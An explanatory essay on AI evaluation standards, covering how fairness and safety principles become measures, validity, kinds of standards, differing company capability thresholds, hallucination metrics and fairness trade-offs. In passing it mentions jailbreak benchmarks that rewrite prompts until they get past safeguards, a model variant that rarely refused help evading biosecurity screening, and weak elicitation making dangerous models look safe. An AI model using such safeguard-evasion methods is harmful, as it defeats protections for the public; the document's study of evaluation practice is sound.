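# Standards for AI safety evaluations: making developers test the same principles in the same way

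## How does a principle become a test, and what can a standard fix?

An AI evaluation is the whole procedure of testing an AI system, from the stated purpose of the test to the interpretation of the result. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a system is ready for release, and governments increasingly want to see the results. The laws and company policies behind this testing consist mostly of principles, such as that AI should be safe, fair and explainable. A principle is a broad aim without a method for testing it. Each developer largely chooses its own method, so two developers who accept the same principle in good faith can measure quite different things.

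One proposed remedy is a technical standard, a document in which a recognised body sets common terms, methods or requirements, sometimes in great detail. The American standard for children's car seats runs to over 18,000 words and gives the temperature at which testers should wash the dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C), according to *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), an explainer from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. With fairness, the difficulty begins before anyone has chosen a test.

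### From principle to score

Social scientists have long had this problem because they try to measure things whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy, ideology and media bias. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier to AI. The framework has four levels: the broad concept, a precise definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting scores. For example, the principle might be "this hiring tool should be fair", where the tool is a program that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview.

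The broad concept covers everything people mean by fairness in hiring. Some mean that the tool should treat two similar applicants alike. Others want it to treat groups alike, such as men and women or people of different ethnic origins. A rejected applicant might mainly want a reason and a chance to object. Some of these demands conflict once they are turned into numbers, so somebody has to choose among them, and also choose which groups to look at.

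The developer next defines fairness. Suppose it chooses to compare men and women, and calls the tool fair if it recommends them at similar rates. Wallach and colleagues want the definition to name its indicators, meaning the observable quantities to count, and say how to combine them. Here the indicators are two selection rates (people recommended, divided by people who applied). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio between 0 and 1, where 1 means equal rates. That definition ignores whether the applicants were qualified. A developer worried about overlooked talent would instead count the qualified people whom the tool rejected in each group. The employer's commercial aims can also shape the definition. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance that nine countries and the European Union issued together in July 2026,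 gives the example of a hiring application that might favour recall, to avoid missing strong candidates, or precision, to filter out weak ones.

The measuring instruments are the working procedures: forms, scoring rules, instructions to human raters, and code. The developer needs a way to identify which applicants are women. Applicants can state their gender themselves, or software can guess it from their first names, which *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) considers fraught even when researchers do it carefully. If the tool gives each applicant a mark out of 100 instead of a yes or no, someone must also decide which marks count as a recommendation.

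Finally, the score depends on whose applications are tested and at which stage the developer counts. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply. The tool lets 140 men and 63 women through a first screen, so the selection rates are 70% and 63%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. It then ranks those who remain and recommends 66 men and 24 women for interview. Those are 33% and 24% of the original applicants, and the ratio falls to 0.73. Both ratios are correct, so a developer who counts at the first screen can report something near parity even though a woman's chance of being recommended for interview was less than three-quarters of a man's. Both ratios may change again if the developer tests the tool on invented CVs instead of last year's real applicants.

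Wallach and colleagues argue that a main benefit of the framework is that it separates arguments about the definition from arguments about the instruments. Applicants can object to a definition in plain words, but they will find it much harder to object to the same choice when it exists only in code. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often skip the definition and go straight from the broad concept to an instrument. One of their examples is StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.) Both relied on crowdworkers, who had only a loose definition and so had to use their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. In practice, people do not always work through the framework's four levels in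 order. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that cost and feasibility often lead people to revise the definition after they have started to build the test.

### What the score is worth

In measurement theory, a *construct* is the quality that testers want to measure, as distinct from the score they get. Teacher effectiveness and fairness are both constructs, and testers can't observe either one directly.

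An *operational definition* states what the testers will measure, how, on what system and under what conditions, precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test. Even a person's height needs one. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether shoes or hair count, and note that sitting height may matter more for a wheelchair user. A workable definition would be "from the soles to the top of the head, standing upright, without shoes".

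A *proxy* is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. American health systems have used models to find the patients who most need extra care, and many of those models predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected for extra care were Black.

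*Reliability* is how consistently repeated measurements give the same result when the thing being measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York schoolteacher with more than 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores therefore reflect whom the police arrest as well as who commits crimes.

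Reliability cannot make up for poor validity. Each reading of a person's height is the true height plus an error, ĥ = h + ε. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. But people tend to exaggerate their height on dating sites, so the average of those readings stays too high however many there are. Similarly, a test of the hiring tool that returns 0.90 every time is perfectly reliable but may still be counting at the wrong stage.

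Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence for construct validity. Testers can ask whether the scores look plausible (face validity) and whether the definition covers what matters about the construct (content validity). A ratio for men and women, for example, leaves out age and disability. Testers can also compare the scores with a trusted measure of the same construct (convergent validity) and check that the scores do not merely track something else, such as the seniority of the jobs in the sample (discriminant validity). They can see whether the scores predict related facts, such as the number of complaints from applicants (predictive validity), or match what researchers already know about the construct (hypothesis validity), though these two kinds are hard to separate. The seventh kind, consequential validity, concerns what happens once people act on the scores. Where school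 districts tied teachers' jobs to their ratings, some teachers began to teach to the test. Validity is a matter of degree, and evidence from one setting may not apply in another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same ideas to language models that grade other models' answers.

*External validity* is the degree to which a test result holds when people use the system in practice. A hiring tool that does well when tested on polished applications for office jobs may do worse when a warehouse uses it to sort applications that people typed on their phones in a second language.

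### Four things a standard can fix

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) divides standards into process-based ones, which prescribe procedures, and outcome-based ones, which set performance targets. For the hiring tool, it is more useful to divide them further by what they fix, which can be a management process, a measurement method, a threshold, or the content of a report. Many standards combine these.

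A management process concerns how the company organises its work. Standards of this kind include ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Under such a standard, the maker of the hiring tool might have to put someone in charge of bias, assess the risks before release, keep records and follow up complaints. An auditor can check all of that fairly easily. But the company still chooses its own definition of fairness, test and pass mark, so two makers could both fully conform while one compares selection rates and the other counts the talented applicants who were rejected. Schiff also warns that badly designed process standards invite superficial compliance.

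If a standard sets the measurement method, developers can no longer choose their own definition and instruments. For the hiring tool, it could require them to measure selection rates at the interview stage, using applicants' own statements of their sex and twelve months of real applications. That would remove the discrepancy between 0.90 and 0.73, but a developer could still sell a tool that scores 0.73, because a measurement method doesn't set a pass mark. Existing AI documents tend to be less specific. Schiff cites two ISO/IEC technical reports, one on assessing bias and one on testing robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs change or degrade), and observes that such documents often don't set precise thresholds. Some only offer a choice of metrics. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a European work item on trustworthiness that was to contain only "example metrics",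 which would let developers pick the one that makes their tool look best.

A threshold is the score or level at which a system passes, fails or triggers a duty. A well-known example is the four-fifths rule in American hiring law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts that group at a disadvantage. The hiring tool passes at 0.90 and fails at 0.73, so a threshold is of little use until someone has also decided where in the hiring process to measure. The federal guidelines that contain the rule partly settle this. Enforcement agencies look first at the hiring process as a whole and, if it passes, ordinarily leave its components alone. A screening tool that disadvantages women can therefore escape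 attention if human interviewers make up the difference afterwards.

The four-fifths rule also shows how much a threshold depends on the value judgement behind it. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools under existing discrimination law. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines embrace an unconstitutional reading of that law. In July the National Law Review described a government agenda that projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. Better arithmetic could not settle this dispute, because it is about whether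 the law should cover group outcomes at all.

Lastly, a standard can fix what a report must contain. Under a reporting requirement, a developer must disclose what it tested, how, and with what result, often in a model report (also called a system card or model card). The maker of the hiring tool might have to state its definition of fairness, the groups it compared, the stage at which it counted, the number of applicants and the margin of error. Readers could then see that 0.90 came from the first screen. The maker could still run only the test that made its tool look best, as long as it described that test in full. Wallach and colleagues want every published score to come with a description of the definition, the instruments and the checks on validity. That is a reasonable minimum, though demanding by the field's current habits.

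### Who writes standards, and how they gain legal force

The best-known international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. They have worked on AI standards together since 2017. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association with a broader membership, writes AI standards that sometimes complement and sometimes compete with theirs. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. NIST, unlike these bodies, is a government agency, but its AI framework is voluntary. Some industries have their own bodies, such as SAE International in transport, and some companies have internal standards. Most of the people who draft standards come from industry. Outsiders usually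 cannot see the drafts, and a finished standard can cost hundreds of pounds to read.

Nearly all of these documents start out as voluntary, but they can acquire legal force in several ways. A government can write a standard itself and make it binding, as the United States did for car seats. It can also refer in its rules to a private body's standard, as the American workplace safety regulator often does. Even without legislation, a court may use a standard to judge what a reasonable company would have done, so following it offers some protection against liability. Public purchasers can also require conformity in their contracts.

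The European Union uses a hybrid called the presumption of conformity. As the European Commission explains the process, it first sends the European standards bodies a request listing the legal requirements a standard should cover. The bodies then draft and publish the standard, known as a harmonised standard. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on the law presumes that anyone who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, and a public authority that thinks otherwise has to prove it. Using the standard is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't use it has to prove by other means that it complies.

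The presumption covers only what the listed text covers. ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide it for the EU's AI Act because, according to the European Commission, its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires. A separate European standard, EN 18286, covers that system. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026. EN 18286 is a standard for management processes, so the maker of a hiring tool who follows it gains the presumption for its quality management but can still lose in court if the tool discriminates.

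## How much do developers' tests of the same principle differ?

Without a standard definition of "safe", whoever builds a safety test has to define it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined how the makers of 210 benchmarks did so. They searched a preprint library and the papers of the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for work that mentioned a benchmark together with a word such as "safety", "fairness" or "privacy". They recorded which risks each benchmark covers, how it converts a model's answers into numbers, and how those numbers relate to real-world harm. They found no new patterns after about 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked each author's coding.

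Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for risks that their makers had defined in advance, such as known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). Another 33 look for new examples of a known kind of failure, for instance by having software rewrite a prompt until it gets past the safeguards. Five test for problems that researchers know well from other areas, such as the drop in performance when real inputs differ from the training data. Only two can find failures that nobody had anticipated. One of them, LLMArena, records what happens when several models interact.

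For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. On such a test, a rude reply and usable instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and just 14 of those come with a principled reason for their scale, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

Only 79 of 210 benchmarks (38%) explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard, so two benchmarks meant to test for toxicity may measure different things.

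Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. They stopped collecting benchmarks when the patterns repeated, so the sample isn't random. They also defined safety broadly, including bias and privacy, so some of the variety comes from benchmarks having different subjects. Published benchmarks are also only part of what a developer runs before a release. Even so, most of the benchmarks could have an outside definition only if the coding were badly wrong. The counts can't show how much the choice of definition changes the results.

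### When the definition changes the ranking

Yu and colleagues also work through an example with published data. AIR 2024, a benchmark that takes its risk categories from regulation, records how often a model refuses harmful requests. On that measure, a model's worst category is the one with the lowest refusal rate. But people ask for some harmful things far more often than others. Yu and colleagues therefore bring in WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots, and calculate

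exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

where the last term is how common that kind of content is in WildChat. The result is a rough estimate of how often users would receive harmful content. These are the figures for DBRX Instruct, a 2024 model from the company Databricks, with exposure converted to a count per 100,000 queries:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful answers per 100,000 queries |
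|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 16.1% | 0.79% | 663 |
| Self-harm | 27.8% | 0.05% | 36 |
| Sexual content | 38.5% | 5.93% | 3,647 |
| Hate and toxicity | 40.7% | 0.14% | 83 |

Violence is the worst category by refusal rate, followed by self-harm. Sexual content is the worst by exposure, by a factor of more than five, and self-harm is last. A developer with a month to improve the model would work on different categories depending on which definition it used.

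The main table in the paper covers another model, Claude 3 Haiku, and contains an error. It lists violence with a refusal rate of 0.806 and an exposure of 0.0115, but the formula gives (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079, which is about 0.0015. For sexual content it lists 0.848 and 0.0012, where the formula gives about 0.0090. The appendix has the two refusal rates the other way round, and its results follow from the formula, so the main table has probably swapped the two categories' figures. On the appendix figures, both definitions put Haiku's categories in the same order, with sexual content worst and violence second, but the size of the gap depends on the definition. Haiku fails to refuse 19% of the sexual requests and 15% of the violent ones, while the exposure to sexual content is nearly ten times the exposure to violence.

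Exposure has its own weaknesses as a measure. It ignores severity, even though one usable answer about planning an attack may matter more than thousands of explicit stories. It also assumes that a model refuses real users about as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical.

The same kind of calculation can reveal differences between models with equal failure rates. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In its cases of suicide attempts that had caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, mainly because the calculation used figures of 59% for ChatGPT's reach among teenagers and 3% for Claude's.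 A parent choosing a chatbot would want to compare the failure rates, but a public health agency deciding which company to call first would want the burden estimates.

### How the leading companies define a dangerous capability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a policy in which the company names dangerous capabilities and commits to certain measures once a model reaches them. All three list the automation of AI research as one of these capabilities, because a model that could do this might quickly bring the other dangers closer.

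The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. The new speed must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has observed, without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

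OpenAI set different thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reached the High level if its impact was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. It reached Critical, the level above, if it could improve AI by itself. One sign of that would be that, for several months, progress equal to a full model generation took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and another for a model that could do the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

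If automation tripled the speed of AI progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which is a fivefold increase. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether tripling counts as "substantially". The three companies also measure from different starting points, so they might not agree that the speed had tripled.

Even one company's wording can be read in two ways. Until April 2026, Anthropic's threshold referred to compressing two years of past AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling progress in what AI systems can do or doubling researchers' productivity. These can differ because doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic (2026) then clarified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do.

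The companies' latest verdicts are therefore hard to compare. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and put GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In the same month Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its own threshold. These verdicts alone don't show that Astra was the more capable researcher, because the thresholds differ. On the 2025 wording, OpenAI's High requires the equivalent of a good assistant, while Anthropic's threshold requires a replacement for the whole research staff or a doubling of progress.

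Anthropic's verdict is also open to dispute under its own threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's model report. His reason is that METR, which evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If that factor measures the same thing as Anthropic's threshold, the central estimate is just below the threshold and the upper one is well above it. The two may measure different things, since research can speed up without progress speeding up equally.

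### Different tests, versions and effort

Even with a shared threshold, each company would still choose its own tests. In its framework, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

In biology, the companies' definitions are closer at the lower threshold. Anthropic's covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and OpenAI's 2025 definition of High was much the same. Both companies place their newest models at that level, so the open question is whether the models reach the next one. Anthropic defines the next level as a model that can stand in for the few experts whose scarce skills are currently the main limit on developing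 new weapons. OpenAI's 2025 definition instead covered a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human help.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 had reached its upper threshold by having people work with the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. According to the report, which Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. Mowshowitz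 agrees, but asks what number would have led to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about the previous version, Mythos 5.1, in September, and said it was somewhat uncertain.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests of another kind in OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have read them. In EUREKA-Bench, the model devises new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and graders score accuracy and novelty separately. A third test, by the firm Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure with harmless organisms the model can complete on its own.

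In Anthropic's exercise, the score depended on what people achieved with the model's help, and partly on their opinion of that help, while in these three OpenAI tests the model worked alone. A model could do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other, for instance by predicting experiments accurately but giving a team bad advice about which details mattered. OpenAI labels all three tests exploratory, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the evaluations behind the High and Critical levels, so the three tests may have had little effect on the official rating.

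A model's name doesn't always identify the system that testers evaluated. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A test of what the model knows might give similar results for both if nothing blocked the answers, but a test of what an ordinary user can get from it would give different results.

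SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how large such differences can be. SecureBio, an outside tester, had 18 days between first access and its final report, and received several variants of the same model. One had no biological safeguards, one lacked only the separate filters that OpenAI runs around the model, and others had the full protections of the public product. An early variant without the outer filters rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. The variants with full protections had refused throughout. A reported refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have been very low or 100%, depending on which variant was tested and when.

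Tests can also differ in *elicitation*, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Too little effort can make a dangerous model look safe. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of a seriously misleading result was low. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the teams reported significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so they might have got further if these had worked better.

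Outsiders can seldom tell how hard a tester tried. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the maximum length of an answer. Where developers and outside testers had both published results for the same test, the outside testers reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers reported none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had, their scores often diverged.

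### Three ways to count hallucinations

Two developers can run the same questions with the same settings and still publish contradictory rankings if they calculate the scores differently. One example is the rate of *hallucination*, which in AI means a false statement that a model presents as fact. Testers often measure it by asking factual questions and letting the model decline when it doesn't know the answer. The resulting "hallucination rate" depends on what the testers choose to divide the number of mistakes by.

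Take two invented models that each answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong guesses | 15 | 18 |
| Declined to answer | 15 | 42 |
| Wrong guesses per 100 questions | 15% | 18% |
| Wrong guesses as a share of attempted answers | 18% | 31% |
| Wrong guesses as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 30% |

Model A is better on the first two rates and model B on the third, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Model A failed to answer 30 questions correctly and guessed on 15 of them, while model B failed to answer 60 correctly and guessed on 18. Someone who wants a model to say when it doesn't know has reason to prefer B, but A is the better choice for simply getting fewer false answers, and it also gives many more correct ones.

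The third rate gives odd results at the extremes. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%, while one that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, uses the third rate for its AA-Omniscience test. Model A has a rate of 50% on that definition with 15 false answers to 100 questions, and a model that got 90 right and guessed wrongly on five would have the same rate. The rate is therefore not the share of a model's answers that are false, and a buyer would also need the number of correct answers to work out how many false answers to expect.

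OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes another approach to hallucinations, reporting how the model performed in cases that users had flagged. Unlike quiz questions, these cases come from real use, but users can flag only the errors they notice.

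## Why can fairness and explainability not be reduced to one measure?

Fairness measures differ in much the same way as hallucination rates, because testers count the same few things but divide them by different totals. Each definition of fairness requires some of the resulting rates to be equal for different groups of people. A developer can publish all of these rates, but it usually cannot make all of them equal across groups.

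### Four definitions of a fair tool

Suppose that the maker of the hiring tool knows which applicants are really qualified. For each group of applicants it then has four counts: the qualified people whom the tool recommended, the unqualified people whom it recommended, the qualified people whom it rejected and the unqualified people whom it rejected. Four common definitions of fairness use these counts:

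- *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates among all applicants, qualified or not.
- *Equal true positive rates* means that the tool recommends the same share of the qualified applicants in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "equal opportunity".
- *Equalised odds* requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool recommends.
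- *Predictive parity* requires an equal positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of recommended applicants who are qualified.

Take two invented groups of 1,000 applicants, with 500 qualified people in group A and 200 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 100 | 40 |
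| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |

The tool has equal true positive rates and predictive parity, but it fails demographic parity and equalised odds. Its maker can truthfully say that qualified people are equally likely to be recommended in both groups and that a recommendation is equally reliable for both. A critic can also truthfully say that an applicant from group B is less than half as likely to get an interview, and that an unqualified person from group A is four times as likely to be recommended as one from group B.

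Any change that fixes one of these problems causes another. To get equalised odds, the maker could let the tool recommend 160 unqualified people from group B instead of 40. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 20%, but only half of the people recommended from group B would be qualified. To get demographic parity, the tool could recommend 500 people from each group, but at least 300 of those from group B would be unqualified. If it instead recommended only 200 from each group, at least 300 qualified people from group A would not be recommended.

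### The arithmetic behind the conflict

One formula connects these rates. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that is qualified, and let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects. In a group of N people, the tool recommends (1 − FNR) × p × N qualified people. For each qualified person it recommends, it also recommends (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones, which is one for every four when the PPV is 0.8. Dividing the number of unqualified people it recommends by all (1 − p) × N unqualified people gives

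FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate, only the first term, the odds implied by the base rate, can differ. Unequal base rates therefore lead to unequal false positive rates, so an imperfect tool generally cannot have both predictive parity and equalised odds.

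*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the program had predictive parity. Each was right about the measure it used. In the data, which counted a new arrest as reoffending, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPVs and false negative rates were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

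In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated in each group, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. The average score of qualified people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of unqualified people.

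Call the average score of qualified people x and that of unqualified people y. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, and therefore y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same for two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both groups only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means the tool must predict perfectly.

### When the conflict disappears

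The three conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues can all hold only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A yes-or-no tool can meet conditions like these in slightly more cases. If it never recommends an unqualified person, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if it misses many qualified people.

Even a tool that predicted perfectly would violate demographic parity, because it would recommend 50% of group A and 20% of group B, the same rates as the flawed tool. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious defect of demographic parity, because it rules out a tool that makes no mistakes. They also object that an employer could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. But both objections depend on the employer's record of who is "qualified" being right. If the record comes from the ratings of prejudiced managers,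 a tool that predicts it perfectly will repeat their prejudice.

In practice, few people insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed a small difference between groups on each measure and looked for models that met the conflicting definitions together. They found many, both by analysis and in experiments on five real datasets, even where base rates differed moderately. If the base rates are 50% and 40%, a tool with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups and positive predictive values of 82% and 78% has false positive rates of 17.6% and 15.0%. The two groups then differ by at most four percentage points on each of these three measures.

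This is consistent with the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. How much a tolerance helps depends on its size and on how far apart the groups are.

Bell and colleagues also found that having fewer places to fill can make the definitions easier to reconcile. In the original example, a stricter tool might have a PPV of 90% and a true positive rate of 50% in both groups. The false positive rates would then be 5.6% and 1.4%, a gap of about four points instead of fifteen, but an unqualified person from group A would still be four times as likely to be selected. A standard that allows a tolerance would therefore have to state whether it means a difference or a ratio. The choice can change which subgroup appears worst off. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic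 Fairness* (2026) cites work by Pedreschi and colleagues in which the subgroups with the largest differences were not those with the largest ratios.

Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that people respond to the incentives a tool creates, and that the conflict would go away if those incentives led to equal base rates. Changing only the data is less promising. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The usual measures then seemed to show parity, but data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

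### Can law or context choose the measure?

Arguably, nobody needs one measure for every purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend any particular definition of fairness, and the use of the tool often narrows the choice. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may demand it, but hard to justify for predicting crime. For a school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing, Bell and colleagues suggest looking at the false negative rate, because the pupils who lose out are those who need help and don't get it.

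In sentencing, a false positive can lead to a longer sentence. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives a long sentence to high-risk defendants and a short one to everybody else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of two groups differ by the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences. If the sentences were 24 and 12 months and the gap were 20 percentage points, the group with the higher rate would serve 2.4 months longer on average. Where a high score leads to support instead of punishment, the same gap could favour that group.

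*Measuring the right thing* (2025) proposes a more systematic way to choose a fairness measure. The assessor first adopts a conception of fairness, such as that of the philosopher John Rawls, and then asks which measure fits it in the given setting. In an example about a bank, the assessor chooses the measure that tracks the kind of case most harmful to applicants.

Legislators can also choose a measure by law. The four-fifths rule uses selection rates, as does the impact ratio in New York City's rule on hiring tools. Other legal systems leave more to the judge. According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), whether a practice is discriminatory under EU law depends on all the circumstances of the case. A court may rule against a tool that passes a fairness measure, or accept one that disadvantages a group if the practice has a legitimate aim and is objectively justified and proportionate.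 European developers can use fairness measures to find risks, but a good score does not guarantee that a tool is lawful.

Group statistics also do not show why a gap exists. A tool might recommend fewer people from group B because fewer of them have a licence that the job requires, or because it marks down applicants from certain postcodes. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causes, which people might judge very differently, can produce identical statistics. To tell them apart, somebody has to examine how the tool uses each piece of information, which is one purpose of an explanation.

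### Explanations for different people

"Explainable" raises the same difficulty as "fair", because people want explanations for different purposes. Four people might ask why the hiring tool rejected a particular applicant.

The recruiter who uses the tool wants to know whether to rely on its recommendation. A good explanation would help her notice when the tool is wrong, so a tester could compare how many of its mistakes recruiters catch with and without an explanation.

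The applicant wants to know what counted against him and whether he can change or contest it. If the explanation is "too little experience", a tester could add two years of experience to his application and see whether the result changes.

An auditor needs to find patterns across thousands of decisions. "Too little experience" may accurately explain every rejection by a hiring tool while hiding that the tool penalises career breaks, which are more common among mothers. One way to test whether explanations help auditors is to plant a bias in a tool and see whether the auditors find it.

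The engineer wants to find a cause she can fix, and can judge the explanation by whether the fix works. She may need technical detail that would be useless to the applicant.

A single score for explainability would have to combine these purposes, and an explanation that served one of the four people well could still mislead another.

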